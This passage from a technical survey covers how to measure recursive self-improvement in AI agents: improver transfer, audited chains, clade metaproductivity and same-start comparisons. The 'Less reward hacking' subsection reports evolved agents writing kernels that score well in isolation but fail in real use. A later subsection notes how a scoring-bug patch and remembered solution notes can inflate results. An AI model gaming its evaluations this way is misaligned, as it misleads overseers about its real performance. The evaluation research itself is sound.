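However, a person could have given the initial improver much of the same advantage by adding a sentence such as "read the evaluation results, find out why tasks fail and fix the cause". The transfer test didn't include a hand-written improver of that kind for mathematics grading. The result therefore shows that the system went from a very poor improver to a competent one, but not that it found anything better than an engineer would write on the first day. A replication should include such a hand-written improver as a baseline.

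The ablation also tests the improver only as a whole. After reading the code, Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the transfer to features like memory and score tracking, but they would have to remove the features one at a time to know which mattered.

#### How different the new domain is

The earlier runs did not include mathematics grading, but it is similar to paper review in that a model reads a long document and must return one of a few permitted labels. The initial agent also scored 0.0 on paper review, again because its answers were in the wrong format. The transferred improvers came from runs that had already fixed this fault, and some of what they learned, such as counting how often each label appears, applies directly to grades.

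The experiment therefore tests fairly near transfer. A more demanding test would use a domain where the initial agent produces valid answers that are often wrong. The improver would then have to work out why they are wrong, and a partial improvement would show up in the score.

Zhang and colleagues do report one experiment with a good starting agent. They combined ProofAutoGrader with a transferred improver and ran the full system for 200 iterations, this time letting the improver change. The score on the 100 test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which gives a more precise estimate, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Most of the gain came from intermediate grades. The new grader correctly identified 43 "almost correct" solutions, compared with 13 for ProofAutoGrader, but recognised somewhat fewer of the fully correct ones.

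A gain of three or four points over a published grader is a respectable result, and more useful in practice than going from nothing to 0.63. It is not an imp@k value, because the improver could change during the run. It is also not evidence that transferred improvers are better, since the paper reports no run in which the initial improver started from ProofAutoGrader. Starting both improvers from ProofAutoGrader would have been the natural way to compare them without the format problem.

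### Longer runs narrow the gap

In the other experiment on mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the head start lasts. They ran the full system for 200 iterations, with self-modification allowed, starting from either the transferred hyperagents or the initial one.

| Start | Improver may change | Iterations | Median test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | No | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
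| Transferred hyperagents | No | 50 | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Initial hyperagent | Yes | 200 | 0.610 | 0.510 to 0.680 |
| Transferred hyperagents | Yes | 200 | 0.640 | 0.550 to 0.720 |

The advantage of transfer falls from 63 points to 3, which is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference is still meaningful because gains are harder to make at higher scores. That may make a real 3-point difference meaningful, but it is not evidence that the difference is real.

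The transferred hyperagents also gained very little from the extra time. Their median score was 0.630 after 50 iterations with a fixed improver and 0.640 after 200 iterations in which the improver could change. Runs from both starting points may be approaching a ceiling of around 0.65, set by o4-mini or by disagreement over borderline grades, so that remaining differences between the improvers no longer affect the score. Alternatively, transfer may only save time. Both explanations may be true, and these runs cannot separate them. Saving time would still be valuable where each iteration is expensive.

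The initial hyperagent could modify itself in the third row but not in the first, and it also had four times as many iterations. There is no 200-iteration run with a fixed improver on this task, so the two rows can't show how much of the gain came from self-modification. The fixed improver may have needed only more attempts, although a similar run on paper review still had a median of 0.0 after 100 iterations.

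A separate group found a difference of about the same size with a cleaner design. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a module to a self-modifying agent that predicts the results of proposed changes. The module evolved on paper review and robotics, then was transferred to mathematics grading. Every condition started with the same task agent and improver. On held-out tasks, median accuracy was 4 points higher with the evolved module than with a new one, and 8 points higher than with the ordinary Hyperagents system. This is not a replication, because the transferred part is different. But it suggests that when the comparison system can also improve, experience from other domains adds a few points on this task, far fewer than 63.

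### No imp@k value for coding

Zhang and colleagues measured imp@k only on mathematics grading. The improver itself does coding, since it edits a Python program, but the agents it produced were graders. The paper reports ordinary Polyglot scores for coding tasks, from five runs of 80 iterations.

| | Polyglot, 50-task subset | Polyglot, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents system | 0.140 to 0.340 | 0.084 to 0.267 |
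| Original DGM | 0.140 to 0.380 | 0.142 to 0.307 |

The gains on the full benchmark are similar, at 0.183 for the Hyperagents system and 0.165 for DGM. The main text describes the full benchmark as largely unseen tasks and an appendix as 165 unseen tasks, so it isn't clear whether the 60 training tasks are included. Matching DGM's gain this closely is a reasonable result for a system without DGM's coding-specific diagnosis step. The result supports the product claim, but it doesn't directly show whether the last improver in a Polyglot run was better than the first.

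The mathematics result cannot fill that gap, because the Polyglot runs used an older base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to edit the code. The starting agent also differs, because it already solves some Polyglot tasks. This would make Polyglot better suited to measuring imp@k than mathematics grading was. A transferred improver and the initial one could both start from the agent that scores 0.084, and the result would depend much less on one formatting fault.

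Other groups have tested the system outside the original experiment, but they measured the agents it produces and not its improvers. *RecurSciBench* (2026) ran it on scientific tasks. Agents that evolved on data analysis gained 0.55% on a set of modelling tasks, while agents that evolved on modelling lost 1.64% on the same set. Both changes are small, but if practice on similar tasks helped most, the agents that evolved on modelling should have done better.

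*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) used games and found that what the system learned on one often helped on another. It also found that most of the system's changes were to the task agent. An improver may therefore change little even when the system can edit it, so anyone measuring imp@k for a "later" improver should first check how far its code differs from the original.

### What Zhang and colleagues leave open

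The paper's abstract states that improvements to the improver transfer across domains and accumulate across runs. The second claim rests on the 200-iteration runs, which Zhang and colleagues describe more cautiously. They write that the improvements "can potentially accumulate across runs" and that the results support the "possibility" of compounding. The experiment does not test compounding in the stricter sense, where improver gains grow from round to round, because it compares only two generations of improver, the initial one and the transferred ones.

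*Hyperagents* concludes that the system falls short of "truly unbounded progress" because the set of tasks is fixed, as is the outer loop that evaluates agents and chooses parents. The paper measures progress in iterations rather than compute, and an appendix leaves comparisons at equal compute to future work. Other limitations listed in the appendix are that the paper-review scores measure agreement with past conference decisions, some of which the base model may have memorised, and that the robotics results come from one robot and two tasks.

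The same appendix reports that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal may be the reason, in which case the improver might still be getting better even though the scores have stopped rising. They have no measurement that would show this. Testing it would require further imp@k runs with improvers from before and after the plateau, on tasks where there is still room to improve.

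## Measuring a chain of successive improvements

A claim that improvements accumulate, unlike an imp@k value, concerns the whole series of agents that a run produces, so testing it requires audit scores from several points in the series.

### What to record

The simplest chain comes from a loop that keeps one agent at a time, the *incumbent*. Each proposal is an edited copy of the incumbent and replaces it only if its development score is higher. The incumbent's development score therefore rises with every replacement, even when some of the gains are due to luck. An audit score is a real test of the chain because it can fall when the incumbent is replaced.

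This invented record shows a short run of seven proposals.

| Proposal | Edited from | Outcome | Development score | Audit score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Starting agent | 0.40 | 0.38 | $0 |
| 1 | 0 | Does not run | – | – | $5 |
| 2 | 0 | Rejected | 0.37 | – | $45 |
| 3 | 0 | Accepted | 0.46 | 0.42 | $85 |
| 4 | 3 | Rejected | 0.45 | – | $125 |
| 5 | 3 | Accepted | 0.49 | 0.42 | $165 |
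| 6 | 5 | Does not run | – | – | $170 |
| 7 | 5 | Accepted | 0.51 | 0.45 | $210 |

The development score rises by 0.11 and the audit score by 0.07. Proposal 5 added 0.03 to the development score and did not change the audit score. The record should include the four of seven proposals that failed, not only the accepted agents. Spending on the failed proposals is part of the cost of each accepted change, which averaged $70.

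To produce such a record:

1. Before the run, set aside the audit tasks and their grader, and decide how many times each audited agent will attempt them.
2. Decide which agents to audit.
3. For every proposal, including those that crash, save the code, the parent, the version of the improver that wrote it, the cost, the development score and the decision.
4. When the run is over, audit all the chosen agents together, with the same base model and the same budget per task.
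5. Report development and audit scores side by side.

Auditing the agents only after the run ends keeps the results from influencing it. It also guards against changes in the base model. If a provider updated the model between an audit in March and one in May, the agent audited in May would get credit for any gains from the update.

The starting and final agents always need an audit. Between them, it is safest to audit the incumbent at evenly spaced points in the budget, such as when a quarter, half and three quarters of it has been used. Picking the rounds where the development score jumped would favour lucky rounds. Auditing every accepted agent gives more detail, but only if the steps are large compared with the noise. If each audit score has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.014, so a single step of 0.01 can't be distinguished from noise.

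Loops with an archive, such as DGM, have no incumbent, so the evaluator must choose what counts as the chain. One option is the ancestry of the final agent. It shows how that agent's code came about, but it can't be identified until the run ends, and it leaves out every branch that failed. The other option is the sequence of agents with the best development score at each point in the run. A user who stopped the run at any point would have received the agent with the best score so far, so this sequence is the better basis for claiming that improvements accumulate.

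### The AIDE² run

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of such a chain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves research agents. A research agent takes some code and repeatedly edits and runs it to improve a given number, such as a model's prediction error.

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on one task until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which pays for both its calls to the base model and the running of its programs. It sees a public score for each program it tries. At the end it submits one program of its choice, which the system scores on private data. An agent's grade is its average private score over all $T$ tasks:

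$$g(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\mathrm{priv}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the program that agent $a$ submits for task $t$, and $r_t^{\mathrm{priv}}$ is its private score. The system runs each task several times and averages the results. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses.

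In the outer loop, an improver reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the incumbent agent's code. The inner loop grades the new version, which becomes the incumbent if it beats the old one. The research agents used Gemini 3 Flash and the improver used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout.

The dollar budget matters because a limit on steps would reward an agent for making each step more expensive. With a fixed sum, an agent can take more steps only by making them cheaper.

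The improver made 99 proposals in eight days, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs of the same procedure accepted two and four proposals, so the loop found improvements every time, but the number varied a lot. The agents that Srikanth and colleagues later audited come from the run with the most acceptances.

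AIDE-human was also the improver for every proposal. The run is recursive only in that each accepted agent becomes the one the improver edits next. It can support a claim of accumulation but not of improver gain, which Srikanth and colleagues examined in a separate "ignition test" with inconclusive results.

#### Private scores can still be development scores

The inner agents never see the private data, so they cannot tune their programs to it. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected proposals that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, and a loop that selected on that score would have chosen them instead.

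However, the outer loop uses the private scores to choose the incumbent and to inform the improver's next proposal. This makes 0.778 a development score, and the highest of many noisy grades. Srikanth and colleagues say that rejected proposals that scored 0.004 to 0.007 below the incumbent were within noise. The seven accepted steps raised the score by an average of only 0.011, so one or two of them may well be luck, since even changes with no real benefit would sometimes score higher by chance.

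#### Four outside benchmarks

In the audit, Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the incumbents from steps 47 and 85, and AIDE-human on four benchmarks that had no role in the run. ALE-Bench has optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has machine-learning research codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task was to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the run. The ± figures are standard errors.

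| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the chain produced a better product. Progress was not monotone, because the step-47 agent scores higher on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, while the step-85 agent scores higher on the other two. Only the ALE-Bench difference between them, 77 points, is large compared with its standard error. Without the audit, the two increases in the development grade between those steps would have looked like general progress.

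The claim that the final agent "matches or exceeds" AIDE-human on all four benchmarks covers uneven results. On FML-Bench the two are indistinguishable, and on MLE-Bench they are about one standard error apart. On ALE-Bench the final agent wins easily, but AIDE-human does no better there than the stripped-down starting agent. The WeatherBench 2 result is striking but comes from three runs of one task. Both evolved agents found the same kind of numerical change in all three runs, while the starting agent and AIDE-human each came close in at most one.

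The gains on ALE-Bench also held when the base model was changed. With a budget of $20 per run, the final agent scored 1858 using Gemini 3 Flash, more than the starting agent scored using the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 (1796). On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the starting and final agents scored within one standard error of each other.

#### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects for high scores might produce agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this with KernelBench, where agents write fast replacements, called kernels, for parts of a neural network. The agents received only each kernel's speed in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in the training program.

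The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program) to 39% at step 47 (15 of 38) and 32% at step 85 (12 of 38). AIDE-human's rate was 39%. The overall fall is encouraging, but the drop between steps 47 and 85 is only three cases. The test also doesn't distinguish deliberate cheating from kernels that fail to carry over for innocent reasons.

#### What the accepted changes did

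The starting agent always builds on its best program so far and includes the whole history of the run in every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it continues the best program under a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench and 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench, which leaves more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

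Other changes had no effect. One rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a program with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which program was submitted. An accepted proposal can contain useless edits alongside useful ones, so its acceptance is not evidence that each feature it describes works.

Some of the rise in grade may reflect the repair of a scoring bug. The private scoring script for one task failed every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. The repair was sensible, but an agent with the patch can earn points that an equally good agent without it would lose. An evaluator who finds such a bug should fix it for every agent and rescore the whole chain. The outside benchmarks provide a check, because gains on them cannot come from a repair to the selection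 tasks.

### Steady, slowing or accelerating

Audited gains over equal amounts of budget measure a chain's pace better than gains per accepted change, which can mislead because accepted changes are unevenly spaced. In the AIDE² run, the first two accepted changes took six proposals and the last two took 38.

It takes at least three audits to see a change of pace, and the estimate is noisier than the scores. With audit scores $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ at equal intervals, the second gain minus the first is

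$$(s_2-s_1)-(s_1-s_0)=s_2-2s_1+s_0$$

If the three scores have independent errors with standard error $\sigma$, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of $\sqrt{1+4+1}\,\sigma$, or about $2.4\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.01$, the gains must differ by about 0.05 for the difference to reach two standard errors. Moderate acceleration would be undetectable in many published chains.

The AIDE² audits suggest that the agent's improvement slowed on all four benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, it gained 3.8 points per proposal up to step 47 and 2.0 points per proposal between steps 47 and 85. Allowing for the unequal intervals, the slowdown exceeds two standard errors on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 but not on ALE-Bench or FML-Bench, where progress may have been steady.

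*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer series, produced by a system called MetaRSI. MetaRSI generates training data, edits the harness and trains the model, so here the base model's weights do change. A *term* is one complete round of improvement that ends with the release of a single system, and every term has the same budget. The model being improved was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and the score is an average over four benchmarks in coding, science and mathematics.

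Tan and colleagues ran five terms in two ways, once with the original improver throughout and once with a separate agent revising the improver's instructions after each term. The table shows the gains in percentage points. It combines terms 3 and 4 because the paper's text gives only the totals and the gains for terms 2 and 5.

| Term | Original improver | Updated improver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
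| 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 | 5.5 |

Both paths slow down. This conclusion doesn't depend on the scale, because the updated path also closes a smaller share of the remaining gap to a perfect score in term 5 (4%) than in term 1 (18%).

Tan and colleagues call compounding the headline result and point out that the updated path's lead widens every term. That lead is a running total, so it widens whenever the updated path gains more than the other path in a term. The extra gain per term shrank from 2.3 points in term 2 to an average of 1.25 in terms 3 and 4 and 0.7 in term 5. Compounding in the sense of growing improver gains would require the extra gain per term to rise.

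The shrinking values in the column also don't prove that the updates stopped helping, because the two improvers start from the same system only in term 2. By term 5, the system on the updated path scores almost 5 points higher and presumably has fewer easy faults left. The updated path's gain also grew relative to the other path's, from about one and a half times as large to twice as large.

The path with the original improver is still useful as a control. It slows in much the same way as the updated path, so the slowing in the updated path does not mean that its improver got worse. It is also useful to measure the time taken to reach a fixed level. The updated path needed 2.5 terms to gain 20 points, while the original path needed 4. This measure avoids comparing gains made at different score levels.

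Gains also shrank for six frontier models when Tan and colleagues let each improve its own harness, without training, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average gain was 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. All six models kept improving, but the last average gain equals about one of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The average score had reached 91.3% by then, so the benchmark had little room left to show acceleration.

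### Judging an agent by its descendants

Chains record how well each agent does the tasks. If a run keeps an archive, we can also look at which agents led to good successors. An agent with a mediocre score may have acquired a habit, such as reading error logs properly, that helps only in later generations.

#### Clade metaproductivity

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* formalises this as *clade metaproductivity*, or CMP. A clade, a term from biology, is an agent together with all its descendants. The definition is

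$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=\mathbb{E}\left[U\!\left(\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)}\mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree of agents, $\pi$ is the search procedure, $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)$ is the clade, or branch, of agent $a$ in that final tree. Score is the rule for picking a winner, and $U$ is the winner's performance on the tasks. CMP is the expected performance of the agent eventually picked from $a$'s branch.

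The paper proves that a system with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine, under restrictive assumptions. For example, only the final agent's performance counts, and finding proofs costs nothing. The practical difficulty is that CMP concerns a future that has not happened yet, so the search has to estimate it from the branch as it stands:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in the clade}}$$

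Suppose an agent has solved 4 of 10 tasks, its child 12 of 20 and its grandchild 3 of 10. The estimate for the agent is 19/40, or 0.475. The child counts most because it has attempted the most tasks. This weighting is deliberate because the search gives promising agents more tasks, which pulls the average towards the best members of the branch.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses the next parent by drawing a random number for each agent and picking the agent with the highest number. Each number comes from a distribution centred near this estimate, and the distribution is wider when the agent has fewer results. The search evaluates agents one task at a time and decides at each step whether to run another evaluation or create another agent. It allows $N^{0.6}$ agents after $N$ evaluations, or about 55 after 800.

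When evaluations run in parallel, estimates from so few tasks make new agents look better than they are, because easy tasks tend to finish first. According to the paper, many agents solved all of their first ten tasks, and their success rates then dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 evaluations.

#### Does an agent's own score predict its descendants' success?

CMP is needed only if an agent's benchmark score is not a good guide to its potential. To test this, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* takes the finished trees from three systems and computes the correlation between the measure each system used to choose parents and the best score among an agent's descendants. DGM and the loop from Robeyns and colleagues use the agent's own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the clade estimate, which for this test excludes the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant,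 because the estimate would otherwise include the score it is meant to predict.

| Predictor and system | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, Robeyns and colleagues | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Own score, DGM | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| Clade estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

The main figures give more weight to predictions based on more evaluations, and those in brackets weight all agents equally. An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only weakly, with a correlation of 0.44 corresponding to about a fifth of the variation. This is direct evidence against the assumption DGM relies on, that a better coder is a better parent.

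The evidence for the clade estimate is weaker than it looks in the table. With equal weights, its correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, only slightly above the other predictor's 0.44. Each correlation also comes from a tree grown by a different search, so the trees differ as well as the predictors. Computing both predictors on the same tree would be a fairer test. The target is also a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of descendants, so a search that gives more children to the agents it favours can raise its own correlation.

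#### Does the search find better agents?

The three systems then searched from the same initial agent with 800 task evaluations each. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. Two sizes of Qwen3-Coder filled these roles for Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
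| Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine did best on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench it solved 34 tasks to DGM's 32. These are also development scores. Its saving in computing time is much clearer, though some of it comes from running evaluations in parallel without waiting for each agent to finish, which is unrelated to CMP.

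A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for development. After 8,000 evaluations, the score had risen from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 8.2 points. The audit used the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, that do not overlap with Verified. On these, the same two agents scored 34.8% and 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points, so the improvement largely carried over to tasks not used in development. The final agent's audit score was about level with the 39.6% scored by SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model.

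#### The Hyperagents growth score

CMP rewards branches that reach a high level, even if they began there. An agent at 0.70 whose descendants all score 0.70 has a high CMP although it has improved nothing. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues use a measure that subtracts the agent's own score. They needed it to pick which hyperagent from each run to transfer to mathematics grading. The *growth score* of agent $i$ is

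$$G_\gamma(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,\gamma^{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score on the validation tasks (or the training tasks if there are no validation tasks) and dist is the number of generations between the two agents. Zhang and colleagues set the discount $\gamma$ to 0.6, so a child's gain counts for 60% and a grandchild's for 36%. They discount later gains because the original agent is less directly responsible for them.

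Consider an agent that scores 0.40 and has a child at 0.50, which in turn has two children at 0.55 and 0.35.

| Descendant | Gain over the agent | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Grandchild, 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.054 |
| Grandchild, 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.36 | −0.018 |

The contributions add up to 0.096, and dividing by the number of descendants, three, gives a growth score of 0.032. If all four agents had attempted the same number of tasks, the clade estimate would be 0.45. The stagnant agent at 0.70 would have a clade estimate of 0.70 and a growth score of zero, so it would rank higher on the clade estimate but lower on the growth score.

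The growth score has the opposite weakness to CMP, since it favours agents that start with low scores. Bad luck in the agent's own score also inflates its growth score, because the formula subtracts the agent's score from every descendant's. If the agent in the example had scored 0.43 on a larger set of tasks, its growth score would have been 0.019 instead of 0.032. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by considering only agents with at least three descendants, but this also excludes the newest agents in a run, which are often of most interest.

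#### Why neither measure replaces imp@k

Both measures take little extra compute because they reuse the tree from a finished run. This reuse is also their main limitation, because each descendant in such a tree may have rewritten the improver before producing its own children. The child's improver produced the grandchild at 0.55, so the original agent deserves only part of the credit. A discount of 0.6 reduces that agent's share but cannot determine what the share should be.

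Unlike improvers in an imp@k comparison, the agents in a tree are also not compared on equal terms. The search chooses where to spend its budget, so one agent may have had 40 descendants and another three, and they may have started from different scores. In the example, the best descendant scores 0.15 above the original agent, but this is not an imp@3 of 0.15, because two improvers contributed and the scores are development scores.

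## Comparing an earlier and a later improver from the same start

A finished run cannot show whether its improver got better, because the improver and the agents it worked on changed together. Chen and colleagues prove that no amount of data from such a run can separate their effects. A researcher has to run a separate test that gives the earlier and later improvers the same agent to work on.

### Why more runs of the same loop do not help

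In the earlier example, two agents both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to agent A and 0.8 to agent B. If the early improver works on A and the late improver on B, the late improver appears to be 0.7 better, but the gains would be the same whether the two improvers were equally good or very different in quality.

| Possible explanation | Early improver on A (seen) | Late improver on B (seen) | Late improver on A (not seen) | Early improver on B (not seen) |
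|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvers equal, B easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Late improver better, A and B alike | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Late improver worse, B much easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

All three explanations fit the data perfectly. In the last one, the late improver is 0.1 worse than the early one on either agent.

The general result has the same structure. As before, $g(s, I)$ is the expected audited gain when improver $I$ works on a system in state $s$. Suppose that the state determines the improver, so that $I=\phi(s)$. The loop then produces data only about $g(s,\phi(s))$. Now imagine a second world in which

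$$\tilde g(s,I)=g(s,\phi(s))\quad\text{for every } I$$

In this hypothetical world, the choice of improver makes no difference, but the loop would produce the same pattern of states and gains as in the real one. Rerunning the loop a hundred times would make the estimates more precise for the pairs of state and improver it visits, but would give no information about any other pair.

The proof assumes that each state always comes with the same improver. Real loops can violate this assumption, because random edits sometimes leave two different improvers attached to the same task agent, and these cases provide some information. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to satisfying it. A researcher could also get around the result by adding an assumption, such as that agents with equal scores are equally easy to improve, but the example shows that this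 assumption can be badly wrong.

Running the late improver on A, where the early one gained 0.1, would fill in one of the unseen columns and distinguish all three explanations.

### The procedure

The most detailed instructions for such an experiment come from Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. Most of them carry over to coding agents. With $I$ for the earlier improver, $I'$ for the later one and $s$ for the starting agent, the survey's definitions are

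$$G(I;s,B,T)=J_T\big(U_I^B(s)\big)-J_T(s)$$

$$\Delta G=\mathbb{E}\big[G(I';s,B,T)-G(I;s,B,T)\big]$$

Here $U_I^B(s)$ is the agent that $I$ produces from $s$ within budget $B$, and $J_T$ is the score on held-out tasks $T$. $G$ equals imp@k if the budget is k attempts and the researcher picks the final agent using validation tasks. $\Delta G$ is the improver gain, averaged over starting agents and repeated runs.

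In practice the steps are:

1. Choose the two improvers, the starting agents, the budget and the audit tasks before seeing any results. The audit tasks must have played no part in developing either improver.
2. Save a frozen copy of each improver, with its base model, and use that copy for every attempt.
3. Make two identical copies of each starting agent, including its code, prompts, memory and tools. Give one to each improver.
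4. Set separate limits on attempts, tokens and evaluation runs, the same for both improvers, and record what each actually uses.
5. Run both improvers over the same period, in random order, so that a change at the model provider does not affect only one of them.
6. Repeat the whole run several times for each improver. Decide beforehand how to count runs that crash.
7. Pick one successor from each run on development scores. Then audit all the successors together, along with the starting agents.
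8. Report both absolute gains, the difference between them and its uncertainty.

The absolute gains matter because the difference between them can be positive even when both improvers lower the score. If the earlier improver lowers it by 5 points and the later one by 2, then $\Delta G$ is 3 points.

In DGM, the same program solves tasks and edits code, so there is no separate improver to save. A researcher can still run the experiment by telling the initial agent and the final agent to each edit a copy of the initial agent's source folder.

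A positive result is also weak evidence of *recursive* improvement unless the system made the later improver itself. If an engineer fixed a bug in the improver between rounds 5 and 10, the comparison will count the effect of that fix as part of the loop's improvement. Han and colleagues therefore ask for a versioned record of who or what changed the improver.

Finally, giving both arms the same budget leaves out the resources spent creating the later improver. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, track that total separately. A later improver may well be better per attempt and still have taken more resources to develop than it will ever save.

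### What belongs to the improver

The hardest step is often deciding what the later improver may bring with it. Han and colleagues let it keep its own code, settings and notes on how to improve agents, but require everything the task agent uses to be the same in both arms. In an evolved coding agent, it is not always clear which parts belong to the improver and which to the task agent.

In *Hyperagents*, one improver wrote a note recording which generation of the paper-review agent had the best balance between accepting and rejecting papers, and what a better prompt should contain. Zhang and colleagues treat such notes as a sign of better improvement, and in an ongoing run they are. But if this improver went back to the original paper-review agent for a same-start comparison, it could reach a high score in one attempt by writing a prompt from its notes. The test would then measure the improver's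 memory of a solution rather than its skill at finding one.

Chen and colleagues rejected a published comparison because its two arms did not have the same starting artifacts. SwarmRSI passes on what it has learned to new tasks, and its developers compared starting with this inherited material to starting empty. The inherited material included parts of solutions.

To deal with this, the researcher can either delete notes about particular tasks and keep the general ones, which takes judgement, or move the comparison to tasks that neither improver has worked on. Zhang and colleagues did the latter in their improver-only ablation on mathematics grading.

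### One starting agent or several

Any single starting agent tends to favour one of the improvers. The run's initial agent favours the later improver, which may have retained fixes for it. The run's latest agent also favours the later improver, because the earlier one has often already had many attempts at that agent or its ancestors, so the remaining faults are those it failed to find. An agent from an unrelated project avoids both problems, but the test then partly measures transfer.

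An improver may also work well only with the agent it evolved alongside. For example, its instructions might refer to a log format that other agents don't produce. Han and colleagues recommend testing each improver on each of several starting agents. If the later improver does better only when starting from its own agent, the finding is still useful, but it doesn't show that the improver is better in general.

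Using several starting agents also makes the estimate more precise, because each one serves as its own control. The table gives the audited gains, in points, for an invented example in which each improver works once on each of five agents.

| Starting agent | Earlier improver | Later improver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
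| 5 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Some agents are much easier to improve than others, and an agent that is easy for one improver is usually easy for the other. Calculated from the five differences, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 0.7, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. Treating the two columns of gains as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 1.6, which is too large to rule out chance.

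A paper should state whether it estimates the average improver gain across starting agents or the gain from one particular agent. The average over these five agents is 3 points, but the gain from agent 3 alone may be 1 point or zero. One run per cell is not enough to tell whether the differences between rows are real, so claims about a particular starting agent need repeated runs from that agent.

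### Shared or self-collected experience

An improver can be better because it uses evidence better or because it gathers better evidence. In what Han and colleagues call a *common-data* test, both improvers receive the same experience. For coding agents, this could be the logs of 100 failed tasks, from which each improver writes one change. In an *interactive* test, each improver gathers its own evidence within the same limits. It may choose which tasks to run, and after its first attempt it learns from the results of its own changes.

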